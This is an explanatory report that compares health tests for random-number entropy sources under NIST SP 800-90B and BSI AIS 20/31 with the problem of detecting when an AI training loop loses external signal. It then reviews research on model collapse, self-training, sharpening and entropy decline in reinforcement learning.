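Hill and Jackson describe an extreme case of this problem. The standard sets no maximum cutoff for the Repetition Count Test, so a manufacturer can claim almost no entropy and still truthfully report that the test is in place. With a claim of 0.001 bits per sample and α = 2^−20, the test raises an alarm only after 20,001 identical samples in a row.

NIST's existing rules let designers improve the tests by calculating cutoffs from the apparent entropy or from large simulations, if they justify the choice. Hill notes that a lower cutoff detects everything a higher one would, and more. Longer windows of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 samples often increase the tests' power too, but they can delay the alarm.

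Merging values, which NIST permits for sources with many possible outputs, tends to make the Adaptive Proportion Test worse at detecting faults. Hill modelled a source with independent 16-bit samples and ten bits of min-entropy. With a cutoff of eight, the test had an over 99% chance of detecting a fault that halved the entropy. When Hill kept only four bits of each sample and recalculated the cutoff, that chance fell to about 1.5%, because the overly common value was now grouped with thousands of others and no longer stood out.

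The errata do not address any of this. NIST (2025) lists two numerical mistakes, one in a table value for a different statistical test and one in a worked example of entropy estimation, and adds that the corrections are not official changes. NIST has also planned a fuller revision of the standard, which Sönmez Turan (2023) described in the workshop presentation *SP 800-90B in Depth and Revision*.

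### Tests for a source's known failures

NIST requires designers to document every known or suspected way their source can fail and include continuous tests for those failures. One of its examples is periodic output such as 101…01, which both approved tests miss. Designers should also consider failures that an attacker might cause, and pay special attention to conditions near the edge of the normal operating range. The standard is not entirely consistent, since it later states that a source with both approved tests needs no others and only advises designers to add some. Kelsey describes the approved tests as a minimum and wants manufacturers to go further, because they should understand their own sources much better than NIST can.

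A test can be very simple and still effective if the designer knows how the source fails. In another of Kelsey's examples, an oscillator locks to the clock and produces 101010…, which then goes through von Neumann's method for removing bias. That method reads bits in pairs, turns one kind of unequal pair into a 0 and the other into a 1, and discards equal pairs. Every pair in 101010… is 10, so the method outputs the same bit forever. A Repetition Count Test would find the fault in this output but not in the raw bits. Kelsey presents testing after processing as an exception that takes extra work, because the designer has to prove that the signal of the failure survives the processing.

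Designers may also replace the approved tests with their own, if they can show by proof or simulation that the new tests meet two conditions:

- If one value appears more than 100/H times in a row, the test must detect this with a probability of at least 99%.
- If the most likely value becomes so common that the min-entropy falls to half of H, the test must detect this with a probability of at least 50% within 50,000 samples.

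Hill calculates that a test with a window of 512 samples can meet the second condition with a power of only 0.7% per window. The test gets about 98 attempts in 50,000 samples, and 1 − (1/2)^(512/50,000) is about 0.007. A source could therefore supply half its claimed entropy for tens of thousands of samples and still comply. Whether that matters depends on how soon a program uses the output to make a key.

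### Germany's requirement for a model of the source

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) takes a different approach in its evaluation rules, AIS 20/31. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, a joint comparison by NIST and BSI staff, that these rules contain no approved health tests. The developer of a physical source must instead choose a start-up test, a total failure test and an online test, and provide evidence that they work. The total failure test must stop the device from releasing numbers with little or no entropy after a breakdown. The online test checks for smaller but still unacceptable defects during operation.

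The evidence rests on a stochastic model, a mathematical description of the random process that produces the raw samples. Schindler (2023), in *Overview of AIS 20/31*, illustrates this with a coin. Coins have no memory, so the tosses are independent, and each lands heads with the same unknown probability p. The developer estimates p from a series of tosses and calculates the entropy from that estimate. The same model covers other coins, and it still applies if p drifts slowly as the coin wears.

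With a model of the source, the developer can work out what a test has to detect. One of the German classes requires at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit. If the tosses went straight to the output, p could be at most 2^−0.98, or about 0.507. NIST's standard cutoff of 589 would be far too insensitive, since a test using it usually misses even a coin with p = 0.55. To distinguish p = 0.507 from p = 0.5 by five standard deviations, a test would need more than 100,000 tosses.

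A real source needs a more detailed model. Saarinen describes a ring oscillator by its phase x, which runs from 0 to 1 over each cycle. Between two readings, the phase changes as follows:

new x = (old x + F + jitter) mod 1

F is the average advance per reading, and "mod 1" means that the phase starts again from 0 when it reaches 1. The output bit is 1 if x is below a threshold D, and 0 otherwise. The jitter is random, with variance σ².

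When σ² is zero, the source has no entropy, whatever F and D are. With D = 0.5, an oscillator without jitter produces 010101… if F = 0.5 and 00110011… if F = 0.25. Both patterns in the earlier table can therefore come from the same fault, so a designer with this model would try to measure the jitter instead of looking for each pattern separately. Saarinen estimates F, D and σ² for a physical oscillator by counting how often each bit matches the one before it, the one two places earlier and so on. Engineers can then measure how these values change with temperature and age, and set health-test limits that remain safe over the device's lifetime.

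A model can be wrong, so BSI also expects supporting arguments from physics, engineering and test data. For some classes, evaluators run a fixed set of statistical tests on the finished output. Barker and colleagues write that such tests can disprove an entropy claim but cannot confirm one, and that a trustworthy estimate requires knowing how the noise is generated. NIST's staff thus share the principle behind the German rules, although their own standard gives designers two ready-made tests that need only the value of H.

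BSI does not require a stochastic model for non-physical sources, such as mouse movements or system timings. Schindler explains that the designer cannot control the computer the source will run on, and usually cannot model it precisely. The designer instead has to estimate the entropy cautiously and compress the samples heavily.

The outside input to a training loop is probably closer to this case. A developer cannot write down a probability distribution for next month's web pages or user ratings the way Schindler does for a coin. A verifier such as a proof checker is easier to describe because it applies fixed rules, but the developer still has no ready model of which tasks the system will attempt or how its attempts will go wrong. If the analogy holds, training monitors would require more caution than tests on a well-understood circuit, and a list of known failures would matter more than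 any general-purpose threshold.

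## What it means for a training loop to lose external grounding

NIST's health tests check samples at the point where noise enters the generator. A training loop may have no single entry point, since one run can mix human text, the model's own text, test results, user ratings and another model's scores. A developer has to decide which of these count as outside input before measuring how much of it arrives.

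### External signal: definition and hard cases

An external signal is training data or feedback whose content or correctness does not depend on the current model. To apply the definition, imagine replacing the model with a different one while the world and the question stay the same. If the signal could change, it is not external. In symbols, an external signal satisfies

P(s | x, W, θ) = P(s | x, W)

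Here s is the signal, x is the question or attempted answer, W is the relevant state of the world (including any fixed rules), and θ is the current model. Given x and W, knowing θ does not help predict s. The model can still influence x, for instance by choosing which problem to attempt.

A program's test results are external because whether it passes does not depend on which model wrote it. The share of human text is therefore a poor measure of outside input. A loop may receive an external signal on every attempt without using any human text, and thousands of web pages may add little if they repeat what the model already knows.

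The table applies the definition to five harder cases.

| Signal | What does not depend on the model | How the model can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker's verdict | Whether each step follows from the axioms | The model may translate a question into formal language wrongly and then prove a different statement |
| Result of a game against a copy | Who won under the rules | The copy may fail to punish mistakes that both players make |
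| Simulator's output | What happens in the simulated world | The model may have written the simulator or supplied its data |
| User's reply | What the user wants, or has checked elsewhere | The user may repeat what the model has just told them |
| Score from a copy of the model | Nothing | The copy shares the model's false beliefs |

An external signal can also be wrong. A flight simulator with an error in its drag calculation gives every model the same incorrect result. A loop that trains on the simulator still gets a signal from outside itself, but the model learns to fly an aircraft with the wrong drag.

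The last row of the table shows a gap in the formula. Suppose a developer copies the model on Monday and uses the frozen copy to grade answers for the rest of the week. The grades no longer depend on the current model's weights, so they satisfy the formula, but the copy will approve any answer that rests on a false belief the model held on Monday. The definition must therefore also require that the judge not be a copy, ancestor or descendant of the model. Even a judge that a different company trained may make many of the same mistakes.

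*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides rewards that need no human-labelled answers into intrinsic and external. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its own answers. In majority voting, for example, the model attempts a problem many times and its most common answer counts as correct. External rewards come from unlabelled text or from problems that are easier to check than to solve.

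Their external group includes models that verify their own answers. Under this report's stricter definition, self-verification qualifies only if the check is a calculation with one right result, such as substituting a number into an equation. A model's opinion that its essay is good would not qualify.

### When a loop has lost its grounding

A loop has external grounding if it receives enough external signal to correct its errors. In the weighted-average model mentioned earlier, P is the true distribution, Q_t is the model's distribution in generation t, and α_t is the share of the update that comes from outside:

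Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

In the long run, the remaining gap between the model and the truth depends on the product of 1 − α_t over all generations, so the current value of α_t cannot be used alone to determine whether the loop is grounded.

Suppose the outside share shrinks over the generations as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The gap is then multiplied by 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which reaches 1/100 after 99 generations and keeps falling towards zero. This loop stays grounded even though its outside share tends to zero. Some loops that keep their old data behave similarly. If the share instead shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2, so at least half of the original error is permanent even though some outside data arrives in every generation.

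An alarm that sounded only when the outside share reached zero would miss the second loop's failure, while one with a fixed minimum share would eventually stop the first loop unnecessarily.

The equation assumes that the truth stays fixed and that each model is an exact weighted average. It also doesn't naturally account for a verifier. A proof checker, for example, may contribute no training text but can determine which of the model's attempts enter the training data.

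### Why a closed loop might degrade

People often claim that a loop without external signal must get worse. The argument needs four premises:

1. Nothing outside the loop supplies, selects or corrects the training data.
2. Each model trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output.
3. The new model reproduces the accidental features of that sample.
4. An outcome that disappears from one sample cannot return.

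If all four conditions hold, diversity falls. Measure diversity by D, the probability that two independent outputs of a model differ, and suppose the new model copies the frequencies in a sample of n outputs from the old one. Two draws from the new model pick the same item in the sample with probability 1/n, in which case they match. Otherwise they pick two separate outputs of the old model, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity after one generation is therefore (1 − 1/n)D. If the sample size stays fixed, the model eventually produces only one outcome.

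Each premise can fail. The first fails when a test suite or proof checker selects among the model's outputs. The second, finite sampling, matters because, as noted earlier, a loop with unlimited samples could stay unchanged. Even finite samples do little harm if they grow quickly. If the sample starts at 100 outputs and doubles every generation, the loop loses only about 2% of its diversity in total, however long it runs.

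The last two premises describe a model that copies its sample exactly. A neural network generalises and gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, so a lost sentence can return. But nothing in a closed loop makes a true sentence more likely to return than a false one. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a closed loop accumulates random changes and has no mechanism for moving back towards the truth.

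### A worked example with heights

Suppose a model represents adult heights as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100 cm². In each generation, a developer draws 100 heights from the model, calculates their mean and variance, and uses those values as the mean and variance of the next model.

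The sampled heights lie closer to their own mean than to the model's mean, so their variance comes out slightly too small. For a sample of n, with the sum of squared deviations divided by n, the expected variance changes as follows:

E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) E[σ²_t]

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so the expected variance halves in about 69 generations (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5).

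| Generation | Expected variance | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm² | 0 cm |
| 69 | 50 cm² | 7 cm |
| 138 | 25 cm² | 9 cm |
| 459 | 1 cm² | 10 cm |

The mean wanders because each sample's mean differs from the current mean by a random amount, and nothing corrects these errors. In this example, the expected squared error of the mean grows as the expected variance shrinks, and the two always add up to 100 cm². By generation 459, the model's heights are nearly identical and typically about 10 cm from the correct average.

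The variance usually declines faster than its expected value does. In a typical run, it halves in about 34 generations, but a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average. Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove the bias. This keeps the expected variance at 100 cm² forever, but the variance in a typical run still halves in about 68 generations. A developer who averaged the variance over many runs might see no problem even while it was collapsing in almost all of them.

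Now suppose that each height in the sample has a 10% chance of coming from a real person. With the original method of dividing by n, the expected variance settles at about 95 cm², and the typical error in the mean at about 2.2 cm. A small share of real data limits both problems here, partly because the real population never changes and follows a bell curve.

### What an entropy reservoir guarantees

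*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* gives general theorems about loops of this kind. In each round, the loop draws m samples from the current model and mixes them with a second distribution, the entropy reservoir, which makes up a share λ of the mixture. The next model learns to match the mixture, with limited training error. The reservoir must cover every outcome in the sample and keep its entropy above some minimum, s. It can be real data, a teacher model, human feedback or a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely.

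Without a reservoir, and with perfect training, the model's long-run expected entropy is at most log m, where m is the number of samples. This is because m samples contain at most m different values, and entropy is highest when all of them are equally common. This limit can be large. It is about 30 bits for a billion samples and 6.6 bits for 100 rolls of a die, although even a fair die has only 2.6 bits of entropy. The theorem therefore does not imply that entropy keeps falling. Training error raises the limit by a term that grows roughly in proportion to m.

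*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* also states that entropy approaches this ceiling at a geometric rate, which cannot be true in general. A fair coin starts at its ceiling of one bit. Refitting it to 100 tosses usually produces a slightly biased coin, so the expected entropy falls below the ceiling.

With a reservoir, the theorem guarantees an entropy of at least λs, minus an allowance for training error. The proof uses the fact that a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies, then drops the term for the model's own samples. A 10% share of a reservoir with ten bits of entropy therefore guarantees only one bit. A loop can do far better than the guarantee, since the height example kept about 95% of its variance with the same mixing share.

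The allowance for training error has a more serious flaw. It relies on a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the slope of the entropy function can change. The paper sets this constant to 1 for Shannon entropy, but the slope of p log p changes at a rate of 1/p, which is 1,000 at p = 0.001 and grows without bound as p approaches zero.

As a result, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the model's samples have collapsed to a single text, and the developer mixes in a 1% share of a reservoir in which 2^100 texts are equally likely. The reservoir has 100 bits of entropy, so λs is one bit. If the next model learns to write only the single text, its training error is tiny because it matches 99% of the mixture, and the theorem subtracts about 0.2 bits for that error. The formula then guarantees about 0.8 bits of entropy, but the model has none.

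Mixing in a reservoir of real data raises the entropy of the training data, but it does not ensure that the model learns the rare cases that developers often add real data to protect.

### Lost diversity and drift from the truth

A loop can lose diversity, meaning its outputs become more alike. It can also drift, meaning its outputs move away from the truth, even if they stay varied. Both happen in the height example, where the spread narrows while the mean wanders.

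An experiment in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* separates loss of variety from worse prediction of real text. A small language model, distilgpt2, repeatedly trained on its own continuations of fixed openings such as "The" and "In". When it always chose the most likely next token, its text became repetitive. When it sampled from the 20 most likely tokens, some variety survived, but its perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose sharply. Mixing in 10% real data limited both problems.

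In Liu and Han's experiment, another example of drift, some models became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, so they would have passed a test of entropy alone.

The same distinction limits what a reservoir can do. A uniform distribution contains no facts, so it can keep a model's outputs varied but can't make them more accurate. Random variation is still useful if something else selects among the results. In another experiment in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, a reinforcement learning agent moved along a line with a small reward peak at −2 and a larger one at 4. With almost no added randomness, it got stuck at the smaller peak. With a 20% share of uniform randomness, it crossed the low-reward region between the peaks and settled at the larger one. The randomness let the agent explore, but it still needed the reward, an external signal, to identify the second peak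 as better.

### Self-training with OLMo-2

By 2026, published results on self-training appeared to conflict. Some researchers had found that models improved when trained on their own text, but others, including Shumailov and colleagues in a 2024 article in *Nature*, had found that models collapsed. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two groups usually ran different experiments. Researchers who reported improvement tended to use strong models, carefully designed prompts and filters, and tests of practical tasks, while those who reported collapse tended to use small models and simple text generation, and to measure perplexity on the original training data.

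To separate these factors, they combined strong models with simple text generation. They used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, whose original training text is public. In each round, a model generated one billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. They measured the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original training text.

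| Model | Real tokens at the start of each text | Average score: original model | Average score: after three rounds | Perplexity: original model | Perplexity: after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
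| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

Every setting ended with a lower average score and a higher perplexity, but some abilities declined more than others. For the 7B model with no real tokens at the start, scores fell from 29.0 to 26.0 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 59.8 to 59.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

In one exception, the 13B model's perplexity fell from 9.61 to 9.32 after the first round with no real tokens. But the same procedure raised it from 10.50 to 10.60 in a separate set of control measurements, so the improvement may not be real.

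The controls also tested whether further training on any text would have lowered scores. After training on a billion tokens from a real corpus that OLMo-2's developers use for later training, the 7B model's average score rose from 59.9 to 60.6. The 13B model's score stayed at 65.3, whereas one round of training on its own text lowered it to 64.5. The self-generated text therefore seems to have caused most of the decline.

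Filtering did not produce a clear gain. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model generate three times as much text as they needed, ranked it by the model's perplexity, and trained on the low, middle or high third. The best of these runs only matched the original average of 59.9. This fits the definition of external signal, since a model's perplexity on its own text comes entirely from the model and so filtering by it adds no external signal.

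A measure of similarity among the generated texts had no consistent relationship with benchmark scores, so lost diversity does not seem to explain the decline. Quality did fall, as judged by GPT-4o, which preferred the 7B model's text to the original corpus in 10.8% of cases after the first round and 1.4% after the third. When each text began with 64 real tokens, the share fell more slowly, from 19.1% to 12.9%.

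Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in simple self-training, and that reported improvements probably depend on knowledge that people build into the prompts and filters. The first claim fits their results, although the losses were only one to two points and the experiment stopped after three rounds. The second claim goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test any successful method without its human-designed parts.

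### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a closed loop cannot learn anything new. Let W be some facts about the world, X the data a model has, and Y anything calculated from X, with or without random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a closed loop, each generation is computed from the previous one and random numbers, so the inequality implies that the loop cannot learn facts missing from its starting model, rules and data.

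A model may contain information that it cannot yet use. For example, an RSA public key contains all the information, in Shannon's sense, needed to work out the private key, which stays secret only because the computation would take too long. Similarly, a long computation can give a model abilities that were only implicit in what it started with.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all programs P that finish within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

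|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the data once the program has captured their patterns. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much learnable structure they contain. The second is their time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. A repeating sequence such as 010101… has little of either.

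When a cryptographic generator stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer output of n bits, the output still has only k bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic computing limits, the output has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The generator's computation makes the output look random but gives a learner nothing useful to learn.

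Other computations do create learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly learned a simple pattern under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and kept improving with more computing power under rule 54. The three rules are equally short and need the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced data with much to learn.

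Self-play is the best-known example. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess and other board games without training on human games. Machine-checked mathematics is similar. A proof follows from the axioms, so it adds no information in Shannon's sense, but finding it can take an enormous search and gives people a new result.

These cases show that a system can improve without taking in new data, but the rules of the game and the proof checker still supplied an external signal. The cases also come from fields in which a short set of rules determines every correct answer, which isn't true of most questions about the world. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. For example, a detailed and consistent map of an imaginary country could have high epiplexity.

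### Sharpening what a model already knows

A language model can sometimes improve without a verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call one such method "sharpening". They start from the observation that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to each question and scores each by the probability it assigns them. Training on the highest-scoring answers makes the model more likely to give similar answers on its first attempt.

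Sharpening does not conflict with the data-processing inequality. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be very hard. Sharpening does this search during training so that the model does not have to repeat it for every question. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step by generating 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step.

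Sharpening depends on what the model can already do. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of giving the correct answer, 50 attempts will include it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that training on selected answers works if the model is likely enough to give good answers at the start. They also show that a reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes work without this condition.

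A bigger problem arises when the model is confidently wrong. In one version of their method, sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling gives 88% and 12%. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 88% if A is correct, but falls from 40% to 12% if B is correct. The calculation is the same in both cases, so nothing inside the loop shows which answer is correct.

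He et al. found that performance rose at first and later fell with many kinds of intrinsic reward. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the starting model, not on the training setup. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the fall, even when the model's majority answers were all wrong at the start. In a preliminary test of rewards based on checking answers, performance kept improving.

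An early improvement is weak evidence that a training loop has enough external signal, because the improvement may come from knowledge the model already had. The same training can later strengthen the model's errors.

### Data, correction or both

The outside input a training loop needs depends on what the model has to learn. For chess or formal proofs, correction may be enough, because fixed rules determine the right answer and the model can generate its own attempts. But some of those attempts must succeed, since a verifier can only select from what the model produces.

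Right-or-wrong feedback is a very slow way to learn arbitrary facts. A model might need ten billion guesses to find an unknown ten-digit phone number that it could read from a single line in a directory. For facts like this, and for anything that changes over time, a loop needs new data.

Data alone are not always enough. A library of correct proofs does not show whether a model's latest proof is valid, and real web pages may repeat a model's mistakes. A loop that trains a general assistant will probably need both data and a way to check the model's outputs, because the assistant has to know facts about the world and also do things that nobody has written down, such as fixing a new bug in a program.

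The comparison with random number generators is weakest on correction, which has no equivalent in a generator because a random number cannot be a wrong answer. A single measure of incoming entropy can therefore be enough for a generator. The developer of a training loop would have to track the supply of new data separately from the supply of independent verdicts, since a loop could have plenty of one while running out of the other.

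## Falling diversity as a warning sign

Developers can measure a training loop's output even when they cannot measure how much external signal enters it. Entropy is one of the easiest output measures to compute, because a language model already calculates a probability for every possible next token. Training software can average the uncertainty of these predictions at every step, much as a continuous health test checks every sample from a noise source. This would work as a health test only if entropy fell below the alarm threshold before a failing loop did serious damage, and stayed above it in a healthy loop.

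*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that in recursive training, entropy falls as frequent tokens gain probability, and performance on rare subjects gets worse early on. In reinforcement learning, entropy also falls when a model learns the right answers, so a drop in entropy can be a sign of either success or failure.

### Entropy on a fixed set of prompts

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for early warnings in a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The first generation trained only on real stories. The planned share of synthetic text then rose by 25 percentage points each generation, reaching 100% at generation 4. Zhang ran the loop five times with different random seeds.

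After each generation, Zhang gave the model the same 2,000 prompts, called anchors, and averaged the entropy of its predictions. Since the prompts never changed, any change in anchor entropy came from the model. Zhang counted a warning when anchor entropy fell below half its starting value. If entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang could also count a warning when the model's internal representation of the anchors changed very little between generations. Zhang defined visible collapse as perplexity on real text rising above five times its lowest value so far and never coming back down.

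The median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs, but the quartiles do not quite fit this. They are 4 and 6 for the warnings and both 6 for the collapses. With five runs, this means that the warning came no earlier than the collapse in at least one of them.

Generation 4 was also the first with no real text in the planned mixture. The typical warning therefore came just as the loop lost its outside input, and the developer could have learned of that loss from the training schedule.

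The sampling settings probably caused part of the fall in entropy. Zhang generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the token probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling them. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, they will appear in its text in a ratio of about 64 to 36. If each successor copied these frequencies exactly and generated text in the same way, the ratio would reach about 84 to 16 in the fourth batch. This narrowing happens even with unlimited samples, so entropy may give a clearer warning in Zhang's loop than in one that samples without sharpening.

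### Recovery after the warning

An early warning is most useful if the damage is still easy to repair. Zhang took four checkpoints from one run and trained each on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table shows the perplexity each model reached (lower is better).

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.93 | 51.25 | 41.40 |
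| Generation 4 | 57.28 | 45.17 | 36.85 |
| Generation 6 | 91.96 | 53.51 | 37.57 |
| Generation 8 | 123.92 | 61.29 | 38.81 |

The last checkpoint ended with nearly twice the perplexity of the first under the smallest budget, but all four ended with similar perplexity under the largest. Zhang concludes that a loop becomes harder to repair before its collapse is visible.

The table supports this only weakly. The generation 4 model recovered better than the generation 2 model at every budget, and recovery was clearly worse at generation 6, the median generation at which collapse became visible. The results suggest that a developer who acted on a warning at generation 4 could still have repaired the model with a small budget, but they come from a single run.

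### Whether the monitor helped

Zhang also used anchor entropy to control training. Before each generation, the software divided the latest anchor entropy by its starting value and squared the result to get a trust score, which it kept between 0.2 and 1. If entropy had halved, for example, the score was 0.25. A lower score reduced the share of synthetic text.

Zhang compared this monitor with several simpler policies. One shuffled the monitor's trust scores, so the software still cut the share of synthetic data, but no longer in response to the model's condition.

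| Policy | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 89% | about 190 million | All |
| Fixed share of 50% | 50% | 13.72 | None |
| Entropy monitor | 27% | 11.91 | None |
| Shuffled trust scores | 29% | 11.56 | None |
| Fixed share of 27% | 27% | 10.94 | None |

The fixed share of 27% did slightly better than the monitor, and the shuffled scores did about as well on average, though their results varied more between runs. The lower share of synthetic text, not the timing of the cuts, apparently prevented collapse.

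Zhang objects that the 27% figure came from the monitor's own runs, so a developer would not have known it in advance. Zhang also expects a monitor to do better when data quality changes during training. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. A developer with no monitor could also have guessed 50%, which prevented collapse in every run but raised perplexity somewhat, so the benefit of monitoring is unproven.

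### A real alarm and a false one

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The starting anchor entropy was 3.48, so the alarm threshold under the halving rule is 1.74. The table compares the unregulated loop with one that mixed in 10% real text.

| Generation | Unregulated: entropy | Unregulated: perplexity | 10% real text: entropy | 10% real text: perplexity |
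|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the unregulated loop, the entropy alarm goes off at generation 4. Zhang's criterion for visible collapse is a perplexity above 115, five times the minimum of 23.0. The loop first meets this criterion at generation 7, three generations after the alarm. But at generation 4 perplexity has already more than doubled from its minimum, which anyone watching it would have noticed. Much of the alarm's lead comes from comparing a fairly sensitive entropy threshold with a very lax perplexity threshold.

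The loop with 10% real text also sets off the alarm, at generations 2 and 3. This is a false alarm, because the loop's perplexity never exceeds 34.0 and both measures have improved by generation 10. Although it later recovers, this loop loses far more entropy in the first generation than the loop that collapses.

With hindsight, a threshold of 1.5 would separate the two loops at generation 4. So would an alarm set to go off when perplexity was 30% above its minimum, which doesn't require measuring entropy. Neither threshold has much support, because each is based on two runs. The false alarm lasted only two generations, while the real one never cleared, so distinguishing temporary alarms from lasting ones might help.

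A fairer comparison would give every warning method the same false alarm rate and then measure how many failures each one detects. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tried this on stock market crashes and on a simulated film recommender whose suggestions narrowed over time. A method qualified if it raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of healthy cases, but none of the 105 configurations of standard methods that Mullett tried on the recommender did. The closest raised false alarms in 1.4% of healthy cases and detected only 11% of the collapses, and Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm.

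An overly low false alarm rate is hardly a fault in itself, but a test that misses 89% of failures has little practical value. In the recommender, diversity was only 0.17 standard deviations lower before a collapse than in healthy cases. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a diversity test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect about 7% of collapses. Mullett left the same comparison for language models to later work. Entropy in language models may fall much more sharply, as it did in Zhang's unregulated runs.

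### Why entropy falls in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers track policy entropy, which is the average Shannon entropy of the model's next-token predictions while it attempts its tasks.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems without trying to preserve entropy. It dropped sharply at first and then declined almost to zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in scores. They found that one simple formula fitted the relationship:

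R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. When H reaches zero, the formula gives a maximum score of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

On this account, a model gains performance by losing entropy. When H is 0.5, the model can still gain up to a(exp(0.5) − 1), or about 0.65a. When H has fallen to 0.1, it can gain only about 0.11a more, so it has used more than four-fifths of the gain that was available at 0.5. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data.

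The cause is how training changes probabilities. GRPO, a common method, calculates an advantage for each attempt by taking its verifier score, subtracting the average score for all attempts at the same problem, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of those scores. Training then makes tokens more likely if they appear in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they appear in attempts with a negative one.

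Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, show that the effect on entropy depends on how likely the token already was:

| Token | In a correct attempt | In an incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Already likely | Entropy falls as the model becomes surer | Entropy rises as the model becomes less sure |
| Previously unlikely | Entropy rises as a new option gains probability | Entropy falls as a rare option loses probability |

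A model usually produces likely tokens, so rewarding correct attempts mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues derived a similar result from the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Hao and colleagues found that this formula poorly predicted entropy changes for individual tokens, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own. In both accounts, though, rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy.

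Falling diversity can become a feedback loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model with lower entropy explores less, finds fewer new solutions and reinforces an even narrower set of old ones.

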